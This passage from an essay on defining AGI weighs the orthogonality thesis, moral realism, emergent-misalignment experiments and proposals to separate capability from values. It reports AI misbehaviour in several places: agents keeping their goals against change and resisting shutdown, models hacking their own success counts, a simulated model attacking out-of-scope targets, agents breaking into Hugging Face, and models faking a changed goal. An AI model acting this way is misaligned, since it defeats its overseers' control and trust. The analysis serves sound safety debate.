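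Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. They reply that human extinction would then be bad only from some people's point of view, and that those who warn about it don't usually say so. The second is that the machine might know its goal was wrong but have no motivation to change it. They think this would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. That seems mistaken, because a machine that knows its goal is wrong and pursues it anyway is one case the thesis allows.

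They accept that a very capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they don't claim that AI is safe. They also say they "could well be wrong somewhere".

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about ethics, since it would be better than people at every kind of thinking. But he expects it to use this ability, like all its others, to serve the goal it already has.

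Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its current goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future.

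Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip the captor can find if the machine refuses, and promises to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The machine works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It has changed its final goal after thinking about it, but not because of any moral insight.

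He answers the complaint about the Go program by distinguishing two senses in which a thought might be "accessible". A superintelligent machine can consider any claim that people can, including the claim that killing everyone would be bad, but it won't necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, for instance. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the claim about killing everyone is false. If "bad" means "reducing the amount of pleasure in the world", the machine can accept the claim and still have no reason to act on it, because its goal is to win at Go.

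The dispute is therefore mainly about premise 2, particularly whether a system that can think about ethics could keep its final goal, whatever that goal was. Müller and Cannon say that the orthogonality thesis "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals". This overstates the thesis, which concerns the goals an agent has rather than what it can think about. Häggström is right that a machine could have every thought on Müller and Cannon's list without acting on any of the moral ones.

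Häggström's own argument also has a gap, because it assumes that the machine starts with one clear and stable final goal. People, the only uncontroversial examples of general intelligence, don't seem to have one. Häggström says that people revise their goals because they are confused about what they want, whereas the machine would have no such confusion. He compares the machine to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But few people would consider the addict a clear thinker, and engineers don't necessarily build machines with a clear final goal. Armstrong notes that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate component that specifies what the system is trying to maximise. Häggström admits that his appeal to stable goals is somewhat circular, since their stability is part of what he is trying to defend.

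### From knowing what is right to caring about it

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. A moral realist can argue that general intelligence leads to good values:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A good enough general reasoner would discover them.
3. Anyone who fully understood them would act on them.
4. Therefore, a good enough general reasoner would act morally.

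Häggström calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but accepts that it would defeat most of his argument if it were true. He points out that philosophers strongly disagree about each one.

The best reason for premise 2 is that a superintelligent machine would have to know many things that nobody can see or touch, such as the fact that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If it could work out mathematical truths by reasoning, it would be odd if moral truths were the only ones it couldn't reach. It would presumably also study moral philosophy, if only to predict and persuade people.

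An example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, suggests that what someone wants can also be irrational. A man cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day, though he knows that he will suffer just as much when Tuesday comes. He isn't mistaken about how to get what he wants, but his preferences still seem irrational. If we can show by reasoning that his indifference to Tuesdays is senseless, perhaps we can show the same about a life devoted to paperclips.

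Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational without being unintelligent, since he could be excellent at predicting and planning. Similarly, he argues that even if every fully rational agent would understand moral truths and act on them, a machine might lack whatever faculty this takes and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. He focuses on planning skill because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, which is a good reason but limits his conclusion. If "general intelligence" means reasoning well about everything, including which goals are worth having, Bostrom hasn't shown that it can be combined with any goal.

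The weakest part of the realist's argument is premise 3, the step from knowing to caring. System B could work out that breaking into the forbidden computer would be wrong and still need a reason to prefer acting rightly to finishing the job quickly. People often know that they should keep a promise or visit a lonely relative and don't do it. Philosophers call this weakness of will and, as Müller and Cannon point out, have long disagreed about it. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and more motivation to act on it, while Hume denied this.

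A realist can say that people fail to act on what they know because they are tired, tempted or frightened, and that a perfectly rational machine wouldn't have these weaknesses. But a machine could have none of these weaknesses and still not care about moral truths. The realist may answer that such a machine wouldn't be perfectly rational. If being rational means being moved by moral truths, premise 3 is true by definition, and the question becomes whether a highly capable machine has to be rational in that sense. The realist would then be in the same position as someone who builds good values into the meaning of "AGI".

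Good values might not protect people even if the whole argument succeeded. Häggström cites a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on it might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would kill us for moral reasons. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine leaves us the Milky Way and converts the other galaxies. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view.

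The truth may also lie between the two extremes. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of a self-improving machine's goals as moving around until they settle. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only on the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a limited number of stable goals, some good for people and some terrible. Developers would then have to find out which starting goals lead to which stable ones, and give the machine starting goals that lead to a good one.

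Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the Tall Order makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if intelligence had no tendency to produce good values, and zero if it always produced values that were also good for people. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should put the overall chance at 10%, which is still far too high to ignore.

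### "Not truly intelligent"

A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, shows how the argument can become a dispute about words. A commenter describes several conversations with people who expected a smart AI to be able to tell right from wrong. He asked them to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine a machine that examines every possible action and mechanically picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. With enough computing power and knowledge, the machine might turn the world into a paperclip factory and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

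The other person would object that "such a machine would not be truly intelligent". The commenter would answer, "Who cares about definitions of words?" If people can build the machine, they are in danger whatever they call it. The other person would then agree that a machine could be unintelligent by their definition and still be very dangerous because it is so efficient.

This is a good answer to anyone who uses the word "intelligent" for reassurance. It also shows how someone can say "not truly intelligent" without committing the no-true-Scotsman fallacy. According to the commenter, the other person kept their definition of "intelligent" but stopped using it to suggest that powerful machines would be safe.

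But the answer doesn't establish that anyone could build the paperclip machine. Another commenter argued that this would be harder than it sounds, because the machine would need a way to tell how many paperclips really existed. It might put one paperclip in a mirrored box and count infinitely many, or alter its own program to register success. Others replied that a carefully designed machine could distinguish between changing the world and changing its own record of the world. They disagreed about whether the machine would be effective, which is an engineering question, and neither side suggested that it would become kind.

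Someone else in the discussion jokingly asks how good a chess computer would have to be before it started trying to feed the hungry. This is a good objection to the idea that skill of any kind leads to kindness. It is a weaker objection to Müller and Cannon, who are discussing machines that can think about more than chess and would agree that a chess computer will never take an interest in hunger.

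### Possible, likely and almost certain

Critics also accuse some defenders of the orthogonality thesis of a motte-and-bailey argument. The thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have bad values. People sometimes treat it as the stronger claim that intelligence and values are unrelated, and conclude that a superintelligent machine would almost certainly have values incompatible with human survival.

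The difference is easy to see in the example of the hundred highly capable systems. The thesis would be true if 99 of them had good values and one didn't, because the one would show that the combination is possible. The stronger claim is that intelligence and values are statistically independent. If $C$ stands for "is highly capable" and $V$ for "has good values", this means that

$$P(V \mid C) = P(V),$$

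or that learning that a system is highly capable tells us nothing about how likely it is to have good values. An argument that something is possible can't establish this. Adults of any height can play professional basketball, for instance, but most of the players are tall.

The name of the thesis adds to the confusion, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's wording does too, because "extremely little constraint" could mean either that few combinations are impossible or that all of them are about equally likely. But he expects developers to aim at a narrow range of goals, and he treats the thesis mainly as a warning to them that high intelligence won't be enough to ensure good ones. That warning is justified if bad values are possible. Anyone who says they are likely needs further evidence about, for example, how developers train their systems and how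 often the training fails.

Good values could be common even if they were independent of intelligence. If developers gave good values to 90% of all their systems, then 90% of the highly capable ones would have them too. To conclude that nearly all superintelligent machines would be hostile, we would have to assume that developers choose goals more or less at random from all possible ones, which none of them do.

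Ben Goertzel makes this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Goertzel accepts that somebody could in theory build a brilliant mind with stupid values, but he thinks the systems people actually build will be more like "mind children", which start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people.

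He also rejects the idea that intelligence is the pursuit of a fixed goal. He sees a general intelligence as an open-ended system that organises itself, tries both to survive and to become more than it was, and changes along with its surroundings. He expects such a system to develop towards complexity and good relations with others rather than towards an obsession with paperclips. As evidence, he says that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more compassion, and that people, who are more intelligent still, extend their compassion more widely.

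The comparison with animals is suggestive, but something other than intelligence may explain it. Mammals feed and protect their young, and many live in groups, so evolution favored those that cared about one another. A machine has no such history unless its developers imitate it. Human compassion also varies greatly. Armstrong points out that many people used to enjoy watching torture and executions, and they were presumably about as intelligent as people are now.

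Goertzel's other evidence is that developers can influence the behaviour of language models through training. This is a good reason to think that people can teach machines values, but it also means they can teach them bad ones. Goertzel also says that the outcome depends on how developers design AGI, who controls it and what work it does early on, so he doesn't rely on intelligence alone. His position supports a correlation between intelligence and good values under the right conditions better than it supports the claim that one produces the other.

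### The claim that generality makes systems less safe

Ali Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, also compares AGI to living things but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment productively and creatively in almost any situation, and adds that the agent does this "on its own behalf". He thinks anything with this ability will inevitably be capable of dangerous behaviour.

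Minai contrasts the qualities that make an agent safe, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, with those that make it good at difficult work, such as autonomy, imagination, self-motivation and lifelong learning. Even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all the qualities in the second group, he argues, because it would keep meeting situations that nobody had planned for. But an attendant that can imagine how a confused patient sees the world can also work out how to deceive the patient. If it keeps learning for years, it may also lose the good habits it started with. Minai concludes that developers can't make an agent both generally intelligent and perfectly safe, and that they should aim for "bounded alignment", in which the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as we expect of decent people and well-trained animals.

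This conclusion follows partly from his definition. An agent that exploits its environment on its own behalf has interests that may conflict with ours, so it is unsurprising that people can't fully control it. A system could meet most capability definitions without such interests, as Chen and colleagues' comparison with the Oracle of Delphi illustrates.

The rest of Minai's argument doesn't depend on the definition. Imagination and planning are useful for harmful purposes as well as good ones, so more capable systems could do more harm if they tried. But this concerns what systems can do rather than what they tend to do. Minai gives good reasons to doubt that anyone could guarantee System A's restraint forever, but he doesn't show that becoming more capable would make A less restrained.

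Although Goertzel and Minai reach different conclusions, both think an AGI's values will depend on how it develops. Minai wants developers to teach it ethics from the start, in stages, as parents teach children. If they are right, an AGI would get good values from its upbringing, and its intelligence would at most make it easier to teach.

### Evidence from existing models

Experiments can test whether existing AI systems can be capable without having good values. Some experiments study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many other situations. In the best-known example, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

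Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. They tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn one narrow task equally well without becoming so badly behaved in general, but found no strong example of this. They could also partly predict a model's scores on particular questions after the narrow training from its internal activity on those questions beforehand. The bad behaviour therefore seems to depend on both the new examples and what was already in the model.

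These results make it hard to believe that a model's good conduct is a fixed consequence of its intelligence, because a small amount of further training can damage that conduct. However, to show that the model's values changed independently of its capability, researchers also need to compare its alignment scores with its capability scores and check that its abilities stayed about the same. A model that gives dangerous medical advice may have become malicious, or it may have become worse at medicine.

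Emergent misalignment also counts against the idea that values can vary in any combination. If a model learns one bad habit and picks up others that nobody taught it, its habits must be connected in some way. Teaching a model one good habit might therefore encourage other good ones.

Comparisons between models of different ability also provide evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every gain in capability brought more restraint, we would expect GPT-6 Astra to have the lower rate.

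But completing an attack takes both willingness and ability, so the figures don't establish that Astra was more willing. If both models had attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in almost all its attempts but Sol in only about a fifth, the figures would be the same. To tell these explanations apart, testers would need to count failed attempts too. The two models may also have had different training, so even a real difference in willingness might not be due to capability.

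Someone who thinks general intelligence brings good values can accept all this and reply that today's models aren't general enough. Moral insight might appear only in machines that reason much better than people do, and no experiment on present models can rule that out. But this reply is useful only if they say what "general enough" means. Otherwise, they could say the same about every capable system that behaved badly, and we couldn't use their claim to predict how the next one would behave.

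Good behaviour in more capable models wouldn't prove them right either, because developers train models to behave well. A better test would be to give models of increasing capability a harmful goal, in a sealed environment, and see whether the more capable ones were more likely to abandon it after thinking it over. Researchers would first have to remove as much of the models' earlier training in good conduct as they could, since that training might otherwise explain the result. They would also have to check that the models had really given up the goal, because a capable model might only pretend to.

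## Proposals for repairing or retiring the term

Researchers can't test whether more capable models abandon harmful goals unless they measure capability and values separately. Public arguments about AGI rarely distinguish the two, and proposals for fixing this differ. Some people would report capability and values as separate results. Others would drop the term, regulate who defines it, or deliberately keep values as part of the definition.

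### Two results in place of one

The simplest remedy is to define AGI by capability, report conduct separately, and state any values condition in an explicit adjective. System A is then a "safe AGI", or more precisely a "restrained AGI". B is an unrestrained AGI, and C is restrained but isn't AGI. This gives all three systems different descriptions, whereas each of the one-word verdicts grouped two of them together.

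An assessment of capability may need to report more than one result. Musser treats a system's level of intelligence as independent of its generality. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gives a way to tell how much of a disagreement is about words. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. In his opening example, taken from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk to stay on the far side. People argue about whether the man has gone round the squirrel. He has been to the north, east, south and west of it, but he has never been behind it. Once they separate these two meanings of "going round", they have nothing left to argue about.

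Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word and ask the parties to restate their disagreement without it. If they find a sentence they still disagree about, and settling it would settle the original dispute, then the dispute is at least partly about the world. If they can't find one, the dispute is probably verbal.

Suppose Leila and Hugo disagree about the sentence "GPT-6.1 Astra is AGI". They ban "AGI" and synonyms such as "truly general intelligence", then compare their views on other sentences.

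| Sentence | Leila | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra is AGI | True | False |
| It can do nearly all expert mental work | True | True |
| It reliably stays within its authorised scope | False | False |
| OpenAI was right to shelve its October release | True | True |

They disagree only about the sentence containing the banned word. Their dispute is verbal unless they can think of another sentence they disagree about.

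Suppose Hugo also doubts that the model can do so much expert work. If Leila convinced him that it can, he would still refuse to call it AGI because of its conduct. They therefore have one dispute about the model's skills and another about the word "AGI", and better benchmarks would help only with the first.

Chalmers also suggests giving each meaning its own label. AGI₁ could mean a system with the capability, and AGI₂ a system with both the capability and restraint. Leila and Hugo can agree that GPT-6.1 Astra is AGI₁ but not AGI₂. They can then discuss which kind a government should prepare for and which kind a company should try to build. If they disagree about that, they disagree about policy rather than the meaning of a term.

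Hugo might still insist that there is a fact about which of the two is really AGI. Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what could depend on this. A survey could establish how most people use the word, but Leila and Hugo already know what the model can do and how it behaves. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over.

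But Chalmers accepts that some disputes about words matter. Courts have to decide what counts as "murder", and people think differently about an act once their community calls it "torture". "AGI" also affects people's attitudes, so Hugo may want to deny the word's prestige to a badly behaved model even if he and Leila agree on every fact. With separate results, he can say openly that the model is very capable and doesn't deserve the prestige. Separate results wouldn't help much with a contract that depends on the word, as Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once did, because somebody would still have to decide what the contract meant.

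A more practical objection is that people will drop the adjective. A company could announce "AGI" in its headline and mention the failed restraint tests deep in the accompanying report. But a values-based definition has the same problem, because listeners who think of AGI as a capability will overlook the values condition without knowing it was there. If an adjective states the condition, they can at least notice when the adjective is missing and ask why. Regulators could also require companies to publish both results together, as food makers must list allergens on the packet.

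Reporting capability and values separately doesn't remove moral disagreement. Chalmers warns that a language may have no substitute for a very basic word such as "good". Two people who disagree about whether a model's values are good might be unable to restate their disagreement without that word and still have a real dispute. With separate results, that dispute falls under values and no longer affects the verdict on capability.

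### Dropping AGI as a milestone or a goal

Some computer scientists argue that AGI isn't a useful milestone on any definition, because declaring that it had arrived would give nobody a reason to act. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which had unmistakably worked and had immediate effects when used. No level of AI capability is as easy to recognise, and the economic effects of AI depend on how quickly firms reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system itself, so it will be clear only in hindsight whether a system has transformed the world.

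These critics also separate capability from power. How much effect a system can have depends partly on the access and authority people give it. System B could do little on a computer with no network connection but a great deal with access to a bank's systems. Someone who assesses capability and values separately still has to assess power, because neither result measures it.

The argument's weakness is that some harms can occur before firms adopt a technology. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had put them to work in the economy. The critics could answer that a rule meant to prevent break-ins should apply to any system that can break into a well-defended network, whether or not it can also read medical scans. This is convincing, but it supports using several specific milestones rather than abandoning milestones altogether.

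Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a related case to researchers. They describe six "traps" that lead a field to choose its goals badly, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- **Illusion of Consensus:** people who share a word assume that they share a goal.
- **Supercharging Bad Science:** vague goals lead to experiments that could hardly prove anyone wrong.
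- **Presuming Value-Neutrality:** researchers present a choice as purely technical when it involves ethics or politics.
- **Goal Lottery:** money, fashion or luck decides the goal, as when researchers compete for the top score on a popular benchmark.
- **Generality Debt:** researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do.
- **Normalized Exclusion:** people whom the technology will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

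Generality Debt is particularly relevant to restraint. A company building a "general" system can easily postpone deciding what the system should refuse to do. If it were building a prescription checker, it would have to decide at the start whether the system could change a doctor's order or only question it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals more specifically, pursue many goals at once and involve more people in choosing them. A specific goal can include both capability and restraint without confusing them. For example, a hospital could ask for software that spots dangerous drug combinations as reliably as a pharmacist (capability) and never alters a prescription itself (restraint).

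They also consider the opposing view, that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. They accept that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the traps, and they don't rule out a definition that avoids the rest. But they point out that people often want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think "intelligence" and "generality" sound so promising that even a careful definition would add to the hype.

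The argument about hype is plausible, but the paper gives less reason to think that dropping AGI would free researchers from the traps. It describes the traps as ongoing problems that talk of AGI makes worse. Researchers competed for benchmark scores in image recognition without claiming to be close to AGI, and would probably continue to do so. The paper relies on examples and earlier criticism, and doesn't compare researchers who aim for AGI with similar ones who don't.

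If the field does want a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This makes values part of the field's purpose rather than part of the definition of a machine. The phrase is no more precise than "AGI", since people disagree about what benefits them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would have people work this out through democratic debate, which seems more appropriate for a question about benefit than for one about what a machine can do.

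In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call the term a "vague signifier" that helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting investment and public money. A precise definition would remove the vagueness, but executives could still use the term to avoid accountability.

### Why the word is hard to drop

Leaders of AI companies have also complained about the term but still use it. In January 2025 Sam Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. He said each of the five levels OpenAI uses to describe progress would count as AGI to some people, and he hoped the levels would replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. That summer he called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Fortune (2025). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also said he disliked the term, and predicted that "powerful AI" could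 arrive by 2027.

Altman has since come close to declaring AGI more than once. Windows Central reports that he said on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by". Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes him telling Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and explaining a few days later that he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". In August 2026 he told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of the year. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, thought the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI, but notes that no accepted scale exists for measuring this.

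Greg Brockman was even less definite when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This could worsen the confusion between capability and values. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so people who hear that the "mission concept" has arrived may think that the benefits have arrived too, which high test scores wouldn't establish.

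The term has also spread beyond the laboratories. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) counts 29 companies that have used AGI language in filings with the US financial regulator since 2023. Even if researchers gave up AGI as a goal, investors would still have to work out what those companies meant by it.

Another vague word may also take its place. According to *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* in Tom's Guide, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk began saying "super intelligence" on calls with investors about a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term for AI. The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI". A listener could easily think Meta had a much more advanced product than Microsoft when the companies had only chosen different words.

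People who want to retire "AGI" can reply that they are asking for specific descriptions, not a new slogan. If people insist on a short phrase, Amodei's "powerful AI" has the advantage that hardly anyone would take "powerful" to mean "good", though it is no more exact than "AGI".

### Regulating who sets the definition

If the argument about how to define AGI will never end, people could instead make rules for choosing a definition. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in the 1950s that some concepts are "essentially contested". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that competent people disagree endlessly about how to apply certain terms from politics, art and morality because the terms both describe and evaluate. For example, two people can agree about how a country holds its elections but disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares more about majority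 rule and the other about minority rights. More facts about the elections won't necessarily settle their disagreement.

Disagreement over a definition can be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the view that "privacy" is essentially contested, and that arguing about it helps the concept adapt to new technology. A definition everyone accepted in 1900 might have covered letters and bedrooms but not a phone's location history.

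*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* claims only that "intelligence" shares several features of Gallie's essentially contested concepts. Gallie also required the rival parties to recognise a common example, and the paper leaves open whether they do. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, since almost everyone accepts that it is general, but people could agree on that example and still disagree about whether conscience is part of what makes it general.

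The paper, from June 2026, sets out a procedure called DAF-AGI for judging how well a definition would serve in public decisions. The user rates a definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria, gives reasons, and doesn't combine the ratings into a total. The criteria are:

- **Testability:** whether competent people could agree on which systems meet the definition.
- **Generality:** whether a system needs ability in very different fields, chosen before anyone sees its results.
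- **Autonomy:** whether the definition makes clear if a system has to set its own goals.
- **Standard of comparison:** whether the definition specifies whom or what the system has to match.
- **Stability:** whether the same rule would give comparable verdicts over time.

The user also carries out a separate audit, which records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, who can check or challenge that decision, and who can change the rule. The audit doesn't produce a rating, because a definition can be good even if its author profits from it.

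OpenAI's Charter definition gets "partial" on all five criteria. A looser definition of AGI as whatever outperforms people at cognitive tasks gets "low" for generality, autonomy and the standard of comparison. The paper then considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definitions, only the performance-based one supports the claim. Three don't, and the economic one is inconclusive without evidence that the systems can replace workers. These results rely on sources from 2024 and 2025, so they may not hold for newer models.

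None of the five criteria concerns values, but the one for autonomy could serve as a model. A definition can get a high rating whether or not it requires autonomy, as long as it is explicit. A similar criterion for values would favour neither side and would give a low rating to any definition that left it unclear whether System B qualified. A values condition would also have to do well on testability, where "stays within its written permissions" would probably get a better rating than "has good values".

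Whoever runs such a procedure could abuse it. The paper argues that countries should be able to challenge and revise definitions they import from foreign companies, which it calls "definitional sovereignty". But it warns that giving the decision to an unaccountable domestic ministry would only change who controls it, so the ministry should face the same audit.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how well DAF-AGI works. Its author chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration alone. The paper says this isn't validation, which would require having other people use the procedure, comparing their ratings, and testing cases the author hadn't picked. Two panels could rate the same twenty definitions independently. If their ratings differed widely, the old disagreement would continue as a disagreement about ratings. The audit might still be useful, because there is usually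 a record of who wrote a definition and who profits from it.

The procedure is also limited to laws, contracts and public announcements that depend on whether AGI has arrived. The paper accepts that research on how systems behave can go on without the label. Microsoft and OpenAI no longer need an official verdict on AGI, but the proposed bans on superintelligence would require a similar verdict, and legislators could apply much the same audit to that word. They might want different ratings, though, because the paper notes that a definition meant to trigger precautions early can reasonably allow false alarms, which would be unacceptable in an official verdict that AGI had arrived.

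### Keeping a values condition on purpose

Someone could also accept that most people define AGI by capability and propose changing the definition. Philosophers call the deliberate redesign of concepts "conceptual engineering". They ask what a concept should do and which version would do it best. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* traces the idea to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a replacement concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple.

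Here the new definition is meant to change what the field aims at. The new concept would be fruitful if, like a values condition on a prize, it gave companies a reason to work on restraint. It could be exact if it named a clear standard of conduct, and it would be only slightly less simple than a capability definition. Its main weakness is similarity to existing usage, since capability definitions going back to Gubrud's would count B as AGI. Supporters avoid the no-true-Scotsman fallacy if they propose the change openly, but they still need to explain why they want the old word and not a new one.

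They could point to marriage, which Chalmers lists among the words whose application can make a serious difference to people's lives. Same-sex couples in Britain could enter civil partnerships from 2005, with nearly the same legal rights as married couples. Many campaigners still wanted marriage itself because civil partnership didn't have the same standing, and in 2013 Parliament passed a law extending marriage to same-sex couples in England and Wales. Similarly, a company might not work as hard to build the first "restrained AGI" as the first "AGI".

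But Parliament controls the legal meaning of "marriage", so the new meaning applied to everyone from a known date. Nobody has that control over "AGI". If some researchers adopted the values condition and others didn't, listeners would have even more trouble telling which meaning a speaker intended. Someone who applied the new definition to a 2015 article about the dangers of AGI would also think the article was about well-behaved machines.

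A new term avoids these problems because nobody has used it to mean anything else. "Beneficial machines" and "humanist superintelligence" already describe something like the goal that supporters of a values condition have in mind. One objection is that companies may ignore such terms because they lack the prestige of "AGI". Brockman's description of AGI as a "mission concept" gives this objection some force, because if the word now serves mainly to inspire people, what it inspires them to build matters a great deal. Yet a company that uses "AGI" so loosely could ignore a values condition as easily as a new term.

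Foundations and governments could also make up for the missing prestige by offering prizes and licences only for "restrained AGI". Anyone who wanted to warn people about B could still call it AGI.
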